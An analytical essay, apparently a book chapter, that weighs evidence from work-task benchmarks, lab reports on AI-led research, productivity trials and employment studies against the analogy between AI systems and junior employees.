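The exam-style benchmark scores that overturned so many forecasts reveal little about whether AI works like a junior employee, because junior jobs rarely involve taking exams. Several research groups have since tested AI on tasks taken from paid jobs. Their results bear on three of the seven assumptions behind the junior-worker analogy, which are that AI has a beginner's level of ability, that its skills are even, and that its errors are familiar to a supervisor. The researchers compared AI with experienced workers, with professionals' finished products, or with a rater's idea of acceptable work. As far as the published results show, nobody gave the same tasks to interns, so the claim that AI works like an intern is always an interpretation of a score.

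### Sixty thousand ratings by people who know the job

The broadest test is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech. It started with the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which a language model could cut the time a worker needs by at least 10%, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for a written answer. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

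The study used 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Five models answered each example in no more than 700 words. The raters were Americans on the survey platform Prolific who had worked in the relevant occupation for at least six months. They confirmed that the example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and scored the five answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. They were not told that AI had written the answers. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of problems such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates. The final dataset had 60,845 ratings.

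A score of 7 means the answer is usable without edits but only minimally sufficient. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

Subtracting these figures from one another gives a profile that doesn't look much like a beginner's. About 40% of the answers needed editing or a fresh start, only 10% were just barely sufficient, 23% were as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. It would be unusual for a new recruit to beat the average colleague that often and still hand in so much work that needed fixing or redoing. Some of this spread must come from pooling weak models with strong ones, and strict raters with generous ones, so any single model may have a less uneven profile.

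The share of usable answers varied less between occupations than one might expect, from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. It was 55.6% for computing and mathematics, where AI's reputation is strongest. These figures cover only the parts of each job that a written answer can complete, so they don't mean that AI is better at repair work than at programming.

The design favours AI in some ways. GPT-4 had already removed the tasks on which AI seemed useless, and the remaining tasks didn't require finding missing information or opening files. Six months in a job is also little experience for judging whether work is as good as an average colleague's. But the models got one attempt and no feedback, and none dates from 2026. Mertens, interviewed by Murray for *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, warned against reading the success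 rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

### How success falls as tasks get longer

The MIT group also asked how much harder long tasks are for AI than short ones. They worked with log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that an answer is usable without edits. Log-odds are 0 when *p* is 50% and rise as *p* rises. The curve that best fits all the ratings is

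ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(*T*),

where *T* is the time the task takes a person. The paper describes *T* only as being in "time units", but its other figures come out right only if the unit is minutes. For a one-hour task, log10(60) is 1.78, so the log-odds are 0.54 and *p* is 63%. For a ten-hour task the log-odds are 0.27 and *p* is 57%. Making a task ten times as long therefore lowers the chance of a usable answer by only about six percentage points.

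The slope of this curve determines what progress looks like to workers. If the curve is steep, AI nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails at longer ones. Better models raise that length, so a group of tasks that had seemed safe from AI becomes feasible within a short time. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If the curve is nearly flat, better models raise the success rate by a similar amount at every task length, which they call a rising tide. Mertens compared the two to standing on a beach, where a wave knocks over a few people and a tide rises around everyone.

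METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known steep curve of AI progress. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and software checks the results. From a curve fitted to the outcomes, METR calculates an agent's time horizon, the length of task (in human time) at which it should succeed half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the misreading that it is how long an agent can work alone.

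On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The log-odds of success therefore fall by ln(4), or 1.39, when tasks become 10.7 times longer. That is a slope of about −1.35 for each tenfold increase in length, five times as steep as in the MIT data. The table gives the success rates that the fitted curves imply.

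| Time a person needs | MIT: usable without edits | MIT: at least average quality | MIT: better than average | METR: Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 58% | 33% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% | 71% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 46% | 25% | 39% |

METR's original plot showed horizons doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. If Opus 4.5's curve moved that far without changing shape, its success rate would rise from 39% to 69% on ten-hour tasks, but only from 88% to 96% on ten-minute tasks. In the MIT data, a year of progress adds 8 to 10 points to the success rate at almost every task length.

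By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the strongest models. Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The Decoder's "METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos" (May 2026) reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

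The choice of tasks affects the estimates even when the method stays the same. When METR (2026) replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one in January, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR's method assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. William Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily at other lengths. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Aschenbrenner's series of school years also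 has unequal steps.

In explaining its time horizons, METR also advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, because the people it tests, like the agents, know nothing about the project beforehand. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so the comparison is with experienced professionals on their first day in a new workplace. That is much closer to Aschenbrenner's new hire, who arrived five minutes ago, than to an intern who is still learning the trade.

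### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between their curve and METR's. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, and these might make its curve steeper because AI almost always gets them right. But when the MIT group refitted METR's original data, leaving out the shortest tasks only changed the slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Pooling 41 models might also hide steep curves for individual models, but those curves were mostly just as flat.

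The remaining explanation is the nature of the work. The MIT group describe a simple model in which a task is a chain of critical steps, and the AI succeeds if it finishes without a fatal mistake. If long tasks contain many more linked steps than short ones, the success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. Someone repairing a complicated program has to get one fix right before the next fault shows up. Answering a 150-word brief in writing seldom involves such a chain, even when it would take a worker a day.

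Differences in scoring probably matter too. METR's software gives a pass or a fail, while the MIT raters had to judge whether a manager would accept the answer. If some raters couldn't tell a sound answer from a plausible one, their scores would vary less with task length than the true quality did, which would flatten the curve. The check on time estimates doesn't rule this out. The 700-word limit may have a similar effect, because it turns a week's project into something a rater can read in a few minutes.

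Each group's choice of tasks also limits what its curve can show. METR needs tasks that software can mark, and it reports that agents do worse on messier work and much worse when people judge the whole result. The MIT group needed tasks that fit into a short brief. In *Rising Tides*, a review of the MIT paper, the blogger thinkingaides praised the researchers for being frank about such limits but objected to their metaphor. The blogger's reason was that a tide reaches everything on the shore, while the study covers text-heavy work that GPT-4 had already judged suitable for AI.

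The difference in slope also makes the two groups' doubling times hard to compare. The MIT paper gives 2.7 months, compared with METR's four. In its model for the best systems of each period, the log-odds rise by 0.411 for every year later a model is released and fall by 0.308 for every tenfold increase in task length. Doubling the length therefore lowers them by 0.308 × log10(2), or 0.093, which newer models make up in 0.093 / 0.411 of a year, or 2.7 months. With METR's slope of −1.08, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of nine and a half months. Measured in log-odds, progress on METR's tasks has therefore been more than twice as fast as on the MIT tasks, even though METR's doubling time is longer. Mertens and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer to report the change in success rates.

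Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will produce usable answers on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time. For answers at least as good as an average worker's, the range is 85% to 96%. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that recent progress continues, and computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling up. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, projected 80% to 95% by 2029 from about 17,000 ratings. The two projections are compatible, but both go well beyond the range of success rates in the data, where the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

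In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compares them with OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. METR had already warned that an eight-hour horizon on its tasks doesn't mean that AI can do eight hours of an established employee's work.

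### Who compared the MIT results to an intern

Press coverage of the March version made the MIT results known as evidence that AI works like a bored intern. The comparison came from a reporter, Tristan Bove, who wrote in Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (3 April 2026) that in most cases the models performed like "a disenchanted intern", meeting the minimum but struggling to produce good work without human help. The main text of the July paper does not mention interns, but the MIT group reposted the article on its own website.

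Within about a week, the Croatian technology site Bug.hr had wrongly credited the phrase to the researchers, in *AI je za posao "jedva dovoljan", tvrdi MIT-ova studija* ("AI is 'barely adequate' for work, MIT study claims"). It also repeated Fortune's mistaken claim that AI's chance of producing superior work never exceeded 50%, however much time the AI had. Time in the study means how long a person needs for the task, and the researchers didn't vary how long the models could work.

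Bove mistook the pass mark for the typical quality. About 65% of the answers by late 2025 met the "minimally sufficient" standard, but most of those exceeded it. Of the usable answers in the July data, only about one in six was merely sufficient, and nearly half were better than an average worker's. The March curves give almost the same proportions. Unlike a disenchanted intern who does just enough every time, these models often did more than enough and often less.

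### Tests of larger pieces of work

In January 2026 Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, introduced a test called APEX-Agents. It uses real queries from lawyers, consultants and bankers, and an agent has to find information spread across sources such as messages, policy documents and spreadsheets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 24% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 23%, while other systems scored in the teens. Mercor's head, Brendan Foody, attributed the low scores to the difficulty of combining scattered information. According to Geo.tv (2026), the study's conclusion was that AI behaves like "an unreliable intern".

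Journalists used nearly the same image for a test in which AI succeeded 65% of the time and one in which it succeeded 24% of the time, so readers could not tell from the word "intern" alone which result a journalist meant.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a similar test to check predictions that AI agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027, according to Yiyou Sun, one of its main authors. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that leading systems completed about a quarter of the test's assignments, which came from working professionals. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reports that the models, which included ChatGPT-5.5, averaged 2.6% on the hardest tasks.

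The hardest test for AI so far is the Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. It uses real projects from freelance platforms such as Upwork in 23 sectors, including architecture, video editing, jewellery design and game development. Evaluators compare the agent's finished work with the freelancer's to judge whether a client would pay for it. At the launch in late 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8% (Semafor, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By June 2026 the best score was 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6 (Human Resources Director, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, 2026). Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI said that agents complete parts of a project but can't reliably finish all of it.

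OpenAI's GDPval, from which Mollick took the numbers for his rule on delegation, covers 44 occupations and points the other way.

| Test | What the AI has to produce | Standard | Best or overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional's piece of work | As good as the professional's version, or better | 72% for the best models at the start of 2026 |
| MIT FutureTech | A short written answer to a complete brief | A manager would accept it without edits | 60% across 41 models |
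| Berkeley test | An assignment from a working professional | Task completed | About 25%, and 2.6% on the hardest tasks |
| APEX-Agents | An answer drawn from scattered documents | Correct answer | 24% in January 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A finished freelance project | A client would pay for it | 4.17% in June 2026 |

Scores in these tests range from 4% to 72%, mostly because the tests differ in how much of the work somebody has done before the AI starts. Differences between the models can't account for a range that wide. The MIT briefs contained all the relevant facts. In APEX-Agents the AI has to find the facts, and in the Remote Labor Index it also has to deliver every file in a form that a client can use. The junior-worker analogy fits this pattern, since an inexperienced employee also does better with a complete brief than with a vague one. So does Skycak's well-read junior, who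 can build whatever others have fully specified.

But this doesn't mean that AI has a beginner's ability. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 sectors, and no intern could produce an architect's drawings, a piece of jewellery and a working video game. AI's low scores partly reflect its poor command of the software used in each trade. In some image work, such as logos, evaluators even preferred the AI's version. To compare AI with juniors, the testers would have to give the same projects to first-year workers in each trade. All the results predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, though Sehwag said in June that she did not expect the scores to rise rapidly.

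### Jaggedness

The flat curve in the MIT study is hard to reconcile with comparing AI to a beginner. Human juniors do small jobs well and large ones badly, so a supervisor can decide what to delegate by the size of the job. In the MIT data, the length of a task barely predicts whether the AI's answer will be usable. Some of that may be noise in the ratings, but METR, using more objective scoring, found similar unpredictability among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

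Karpathy named this unevenness "jagged intelligence" in 2024, much the same idea as Mollick's "jagged frontier". The Indian Express quotes Karpathy contrasting AI with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Forecasts that place AI in a school year or a job grade are based on the assumption that its abilities are similarly even.

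Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and others had tested the idea a year earlier. "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" (2023) reports how 758 people at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, did on realistic tasks. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12% more work, finished 25% faster and produced better results. On another task, designed to look similar but be beyond GPT-4's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely than consultants without AI to reach the correct answer. These results are for a 2023 model, but the experiment is still one of the clearest demonstrations that competent people can fail to notice where AI's ability ends.

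The gaps can also close quickly. In spring 2026 François Chollet, an AI researcher, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. Untrained people can solve all of them. The best model at the time scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026), and Chollet said that AI has "a lot of different skills" but no general intelligence. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI ("OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3," September 2026). A failure on one kind of task at one date is therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit, though other gaps may not close as quickly.

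### Errors that no supervisor would expect

The best-known example of an unfamiliar error comes from Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka. He told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Any intern would have seen that the car has to get to the shop. The Indian Express compares this with AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad a few months earlier. This is one trick question, and developers can train models to answer it, so it shows what kind of error is possible but not how common such errors are.

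Work tests give a better idea of how common different failures are. On the Remote Labor Index, nearly half of the agents' projects failed because of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and almost one in five had basic technical problems such as corrupt files, according to a Washington Post analysis quoted in Wonkette's *AI May Be 'Coming For Our Jobs,' But It Really Sucks*. These categories evidently overlap. Most of these failures would be easy to catch, since supervisors already see poor and unfinished work from human juniors and would notice a file that won't open.

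Damage is more dangerous in a document that looks finished. Futurism's *Microsoft AI Researchers Just Discovered Something* reports that when Microsoft researchers gave complex document assignments to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The researchers' paper had not yet been peer reviewed. A careless junior might make mistakes in the paragraph she was asked to change, and her supervisor would look for them there. If an AI system also alters other paragraphs, a supervisor who checks only the requested change will miss those mistakes.

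None of these tests measured whether supervisors catch AI's errors less often than a junior's. An experiment could do so by planting an equal number of mistakes in AI's work and a junior's, using mistakes typical of each, and counting how many an experienced reviewer finds. The 2023 consulting experiment comes closest, since consultants using AI accepted wrong conclusions that colleagues without it avoided, but it had no junior's work for comparison.

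### Taste and judgement

By November 2026, Mollick thought that jaggedness had changed in kind. After using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick (2026) called it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He writes that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

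Mollick asked the model to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading, and to make it enjoyable. The model researched the course, wrote pages on all 35 major works and had other AI agents check the text. Mollick found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden had said about the poem. Each fix took minutes, but the model identified none of these problems itself.

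In another trial, Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take him no more than twenty minutes a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning, then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. He stopped the trial before the model could run the business, partly because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them good value.

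One expert ran these trials on tasks he chose himself, and he couldn't always tell whether a weak result was the AI's fault or his own for not explaining what he wanted. METR's November update also found weak judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, given by Newsroom America and similar to Lin's point about self-improvement, is that a computer can't check the choice of a research direction the way it can check code or mathematics.

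The result on philosophical arguments is the more informative of the two because people did the same task. Designing an evaluation that METR's researchers would want to use is difficult for human specialists too. Without knowing how many human designs would pass, a reader can't tell from a score of zero whether AI is at an intern's level or only below an expert's. A first-year researcher would probably also fail, but could ask the staff why they rejected the design and try again the next week.

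## Evidence from workplaces where AI is given junior work

In October 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI two goals. By September 2026 it was to have an AI assistant that could help with research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 a more capable system that could work as a researcher. On 6 September 2026 the company said it had met the first goal, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

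The "research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026) does clearly specified jobs, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Few human interns could do that, so "intern" describes the system's role rather than its skill level. People set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a model. OpenAI also wants the AI researcher it plans for 2028 to work under human supervision, but it has set no test for when a system counts as a researcher.

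### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured it

OpenAI assessed its AI intern by measuring how much its staff used AI agents, how much code they wrote and how many experiments they ran, rather than by examining it as a university would. All three measures rose during 2026. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and grouped the rest by how long a person would probably have needed.

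Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Those are the longest tasks for which OpenAI gives a figure in its text, and they take a day at most, while the definition calls for work lasting a few days. OpenAI also doesn't say what score would have counted as missing the target.

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, is subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks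 they hand over, rather than from better agents.

Results differ greatly between kinds of work, which the average does not show. The table's figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success rate |
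|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

A supervisor might expect much the same order from a human junior, who can watch a training run long before he can write the core software. The second row fits the intern analogy less well, because the agents have largely replaced office hours, where interns in most firms go for help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them, apparently because researchers now ask the agents.

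In "Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs" (September 2026), Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the estimate weights tasks by the time people would spend on them. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all this work, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks its staff chose to delegate, so the two numbers can't be used to rank the companies.

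Both companies measured themselves, partly with AI. OpenAI's classifier judged the agents, and Claude supplied some of the ratings behind its own index. Each company also has a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead. Even an honest company could inflate such a figure, for example by counting a task as led by AI when a person had done the hard part while writing the prompt.

### Checks from outside

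"Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (Kirgis and co-authors, July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 in two case studies. The agents were given the research questions behind unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the answers could not have been in the training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and co-authors repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

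Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else attempts their own question. Still, the result fits Skycak's description of a junior who can build whatever others have specified. It also fits what OpenAI's researchers reported in November. According to Infobae, they said agents lacked "research taste" and produced sloppy work that needs close review, and they credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers working on the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

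METR had much wider access to a company, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports METR's main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which people used largely as a research assistant while staying in control.

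This supports Anthropic's claim that AI does useful research work, but it doesn't confirm the 26%. METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must largely trust METR's judgement. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

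### The employee who doesn't learn

A firm puts up with an intern who needs correcting because the intern remembers the corrections and improves. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI systems don't improve this way. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for his business that tidied transcripts, picked out clips and helped with essays. He rated their work at about five out of ten, which he thought impressive, but he had no good way to make them better at the job. His human editors had become extremely good by building up context, examining their failures and picking up small improvements as they practised.

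Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because of what they learn there rather than their raw intelligence, that a released model's parameters don't change when somebody corrects it, and that instructions are a poor substitute for learning. He therefore rejected the common view that today's models could already replace a large part of office work if managers were less conservative. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the slow spread of AI mostly by the time institutions take to adapt, whereas Patel thinks firms hold back largely because the technology can't yet do the job.

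He supports the third step with an analogy to learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that each pupil had to leave after the first mistake, and the teacher wrote down what went wrong for the next pupil. No pupil would ever play well, however good the notes became. The comparison is strongest where skill is hard to put into words, as it is in music or video editing. Much office knowledge is easier to write down. An accountant who learns that a client wants invoices in euros can tell the next accountant in one sentence.

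People who disagree with Patel have offered three substitutes for learning on the job. The simplest is long context. A model can read a great deal of material before it answers, and it adapts to corrections while they remain in its input. Patel agrees that models often become much more useful partway through a session, but they can lose what they learned when the session ends or grows so long that the software replaces the record with a summary. He describes Claude Code undoing an improvement he had struggled to work out with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

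An AI agent can save notes after each job and read them before the next, and many programmers keep a file of instructions for their coding agent to read at the start of every session. Notes work well for rules and facts but less well for taste. One advantage over human memory is that a thousand copies of an agent can read the same note at once, while an intern who leaves takes most of what she learned with her.

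The third substitute is the frequent release of new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. If each release removes most of the errors that users were correcting, it matters less that the old model never learned from the corrections. But general training can remove only general errors. It can't teach a model why a particular customer left last year unless somebody gives it the records.

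As of late 2026 the evidence doesn't settle which side is right. OpenAI's success rates doubled between March and October, but the company used several successive models in those months, so the rise doesn't show that any of them learned on the job. OpenAI thinks researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would explain part of the rise. A survey of OpenAI staff seems to count against Patel. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, even though the engineer would learn on the job.

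But their choice was hypothetical, and programming is the work that suits current models best. METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey, which Anthropic cited in a risk report, for its small sample and its framing, and because it is hard to get people to judge such things accurately. A more useful survey would ask people in other occupations whether they still made the same corrections after a year of using the model.

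In *Science at the Frontier*, researchers at OpenAI and two universities analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026). On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. The count is a poor measure of errors, since a scientist may accept a wrong answer or correct it outside the chat. A human assistant would remember some of those questions and corrections a month later, but ChatGPT does so only if the software saves them.

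Patel gave AI an even chance of learning on the job as easily as a person, in any office work, by 2032. In December 2025 he added that AI companies would probably release something they call continual learning within a year, but that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He also expects the effect to be abrupt, because copies of one model could pool what each had learned in a different job. An AI that learned this way would no longer resemble a junior employee, since no person can acquire the experience of a thousand colleagues.

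### Many workers and one reviewer

The assumption that AI is one worker at human speed no longer holds. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, and more than a tenth had at least 16. The average researcher's agents ran for a combined 46 hours or so per calendar day, equal to 5.7 eight-hour workdays, up from half a workday in May. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's list prices.

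Running time shows how much work people hand over to agents, as eWeek points out about an earlier figure, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night on a wrong idea adds eight hours to the total. A person also has to decide whether each result is right and what to do with it.

Mollick's rule for delegation shows how checking and failures limit the gain from giving work to AI. In his figures, a task takes seven hours by hand, checking the AI's version takes one hour, and that version has a 72% chance of being good enough. Somebody who redoes the failures by hand spends an average of 1 + 0.28 × 7 hours on each task, or 2.96 hours, and so works about 2.4 times as fast. Running sixteen agents at once would not let the person finish more tasks in a day unless checking became quicker or failures rarer, because every result still has to be checked. Even if the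 AI never failed, the hour of checking would limit the gain to sevenfold.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive on average. For that to be true of their whole job, their own part of the work, including instructing and checking the AI, would have to take no more than five minutes for each hour the work used to take. This seems possible for some tasks, such as small repairs that a test can confirm. Staff may also be counting work they would never have bothered to do by hand, which is worth less to the company than the hours it would have taken.

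People are also poor judges of their own speed. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. They expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and spent time reading and repairing what it wrote.

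That result is out of date as a measure of current tools. In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), programmers from the first trial who took part again worked about 18% faster with AI, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown. The estimate was probably too low, because many programmers refused to do certain tasks without AI, which kept the tasks where it helped most out of the trial. The earlier finding that people misjudge their own speed-up is harder to dismiss, and no later trial has shown that their judgment has improved.

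Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised releases, the finished versions that reach users, by only 30%, according to "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026), an article from MIT's business school. Downloads did not rise to match. At those figures, programmers do more than twice as much coding for each release as before.

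Review is one likely reason for the gap between code and releases. A study of 802 developers that he co-wrote also describes code being produced faster than it can be reviewed. In 2025 Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported that teams with high AI use merged 98% more code changes while the time spent on review rose by 91%. Faros profits from such findings, and its comparison doesn't show that AI was the cause. AI may also write longer programs than a task needs, or programmers may now attempt small projects that nobody else wants. It may also take more than a year for extra code to become extra products, in which case the gap will narrow.

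A supervisor can keep up with a single intern, who produces roughly as much as the supervisor can read and asks questions while working. Someone with 16 agents is more like an editor who suddenly receives far more manuscripts than before and has no extra hours to read them. Agents that made fewer mistakes would help, and so would automatic tests where a machine can recognise a good result.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

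If AI does junior work, employers should need fewer juniors. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University looked for this effect in payroll records covering millions of American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In an August 2026 update, "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", they estimated that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

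Something other than AI may have caused the drop. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and a tax change that year made it more expensive to employ programmers. Brynjolfsson and co-authors compared workers within the same firm, so that a shock to the whole firm would cancel out, and the drop remained. Congress also reversed most of the tax change in July 2025, and the gap has not closed since. The within-firm comparison could still miss a shock that affects only a firm's young programmers.

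In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini identified firms that had advertised for people to bring generative AI into the business. They found that junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms from early 2023, mainly because these firms hired fewer juniors. Firms that adopt new technology early differ from others in many ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

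By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, reports almost no change in workers' pay or hours. It links surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and rules out average effects larger than 1%. These averages cover workers of all ages, so they could hide a fall in hiring of the youngest. The data also end before capable agents existed, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

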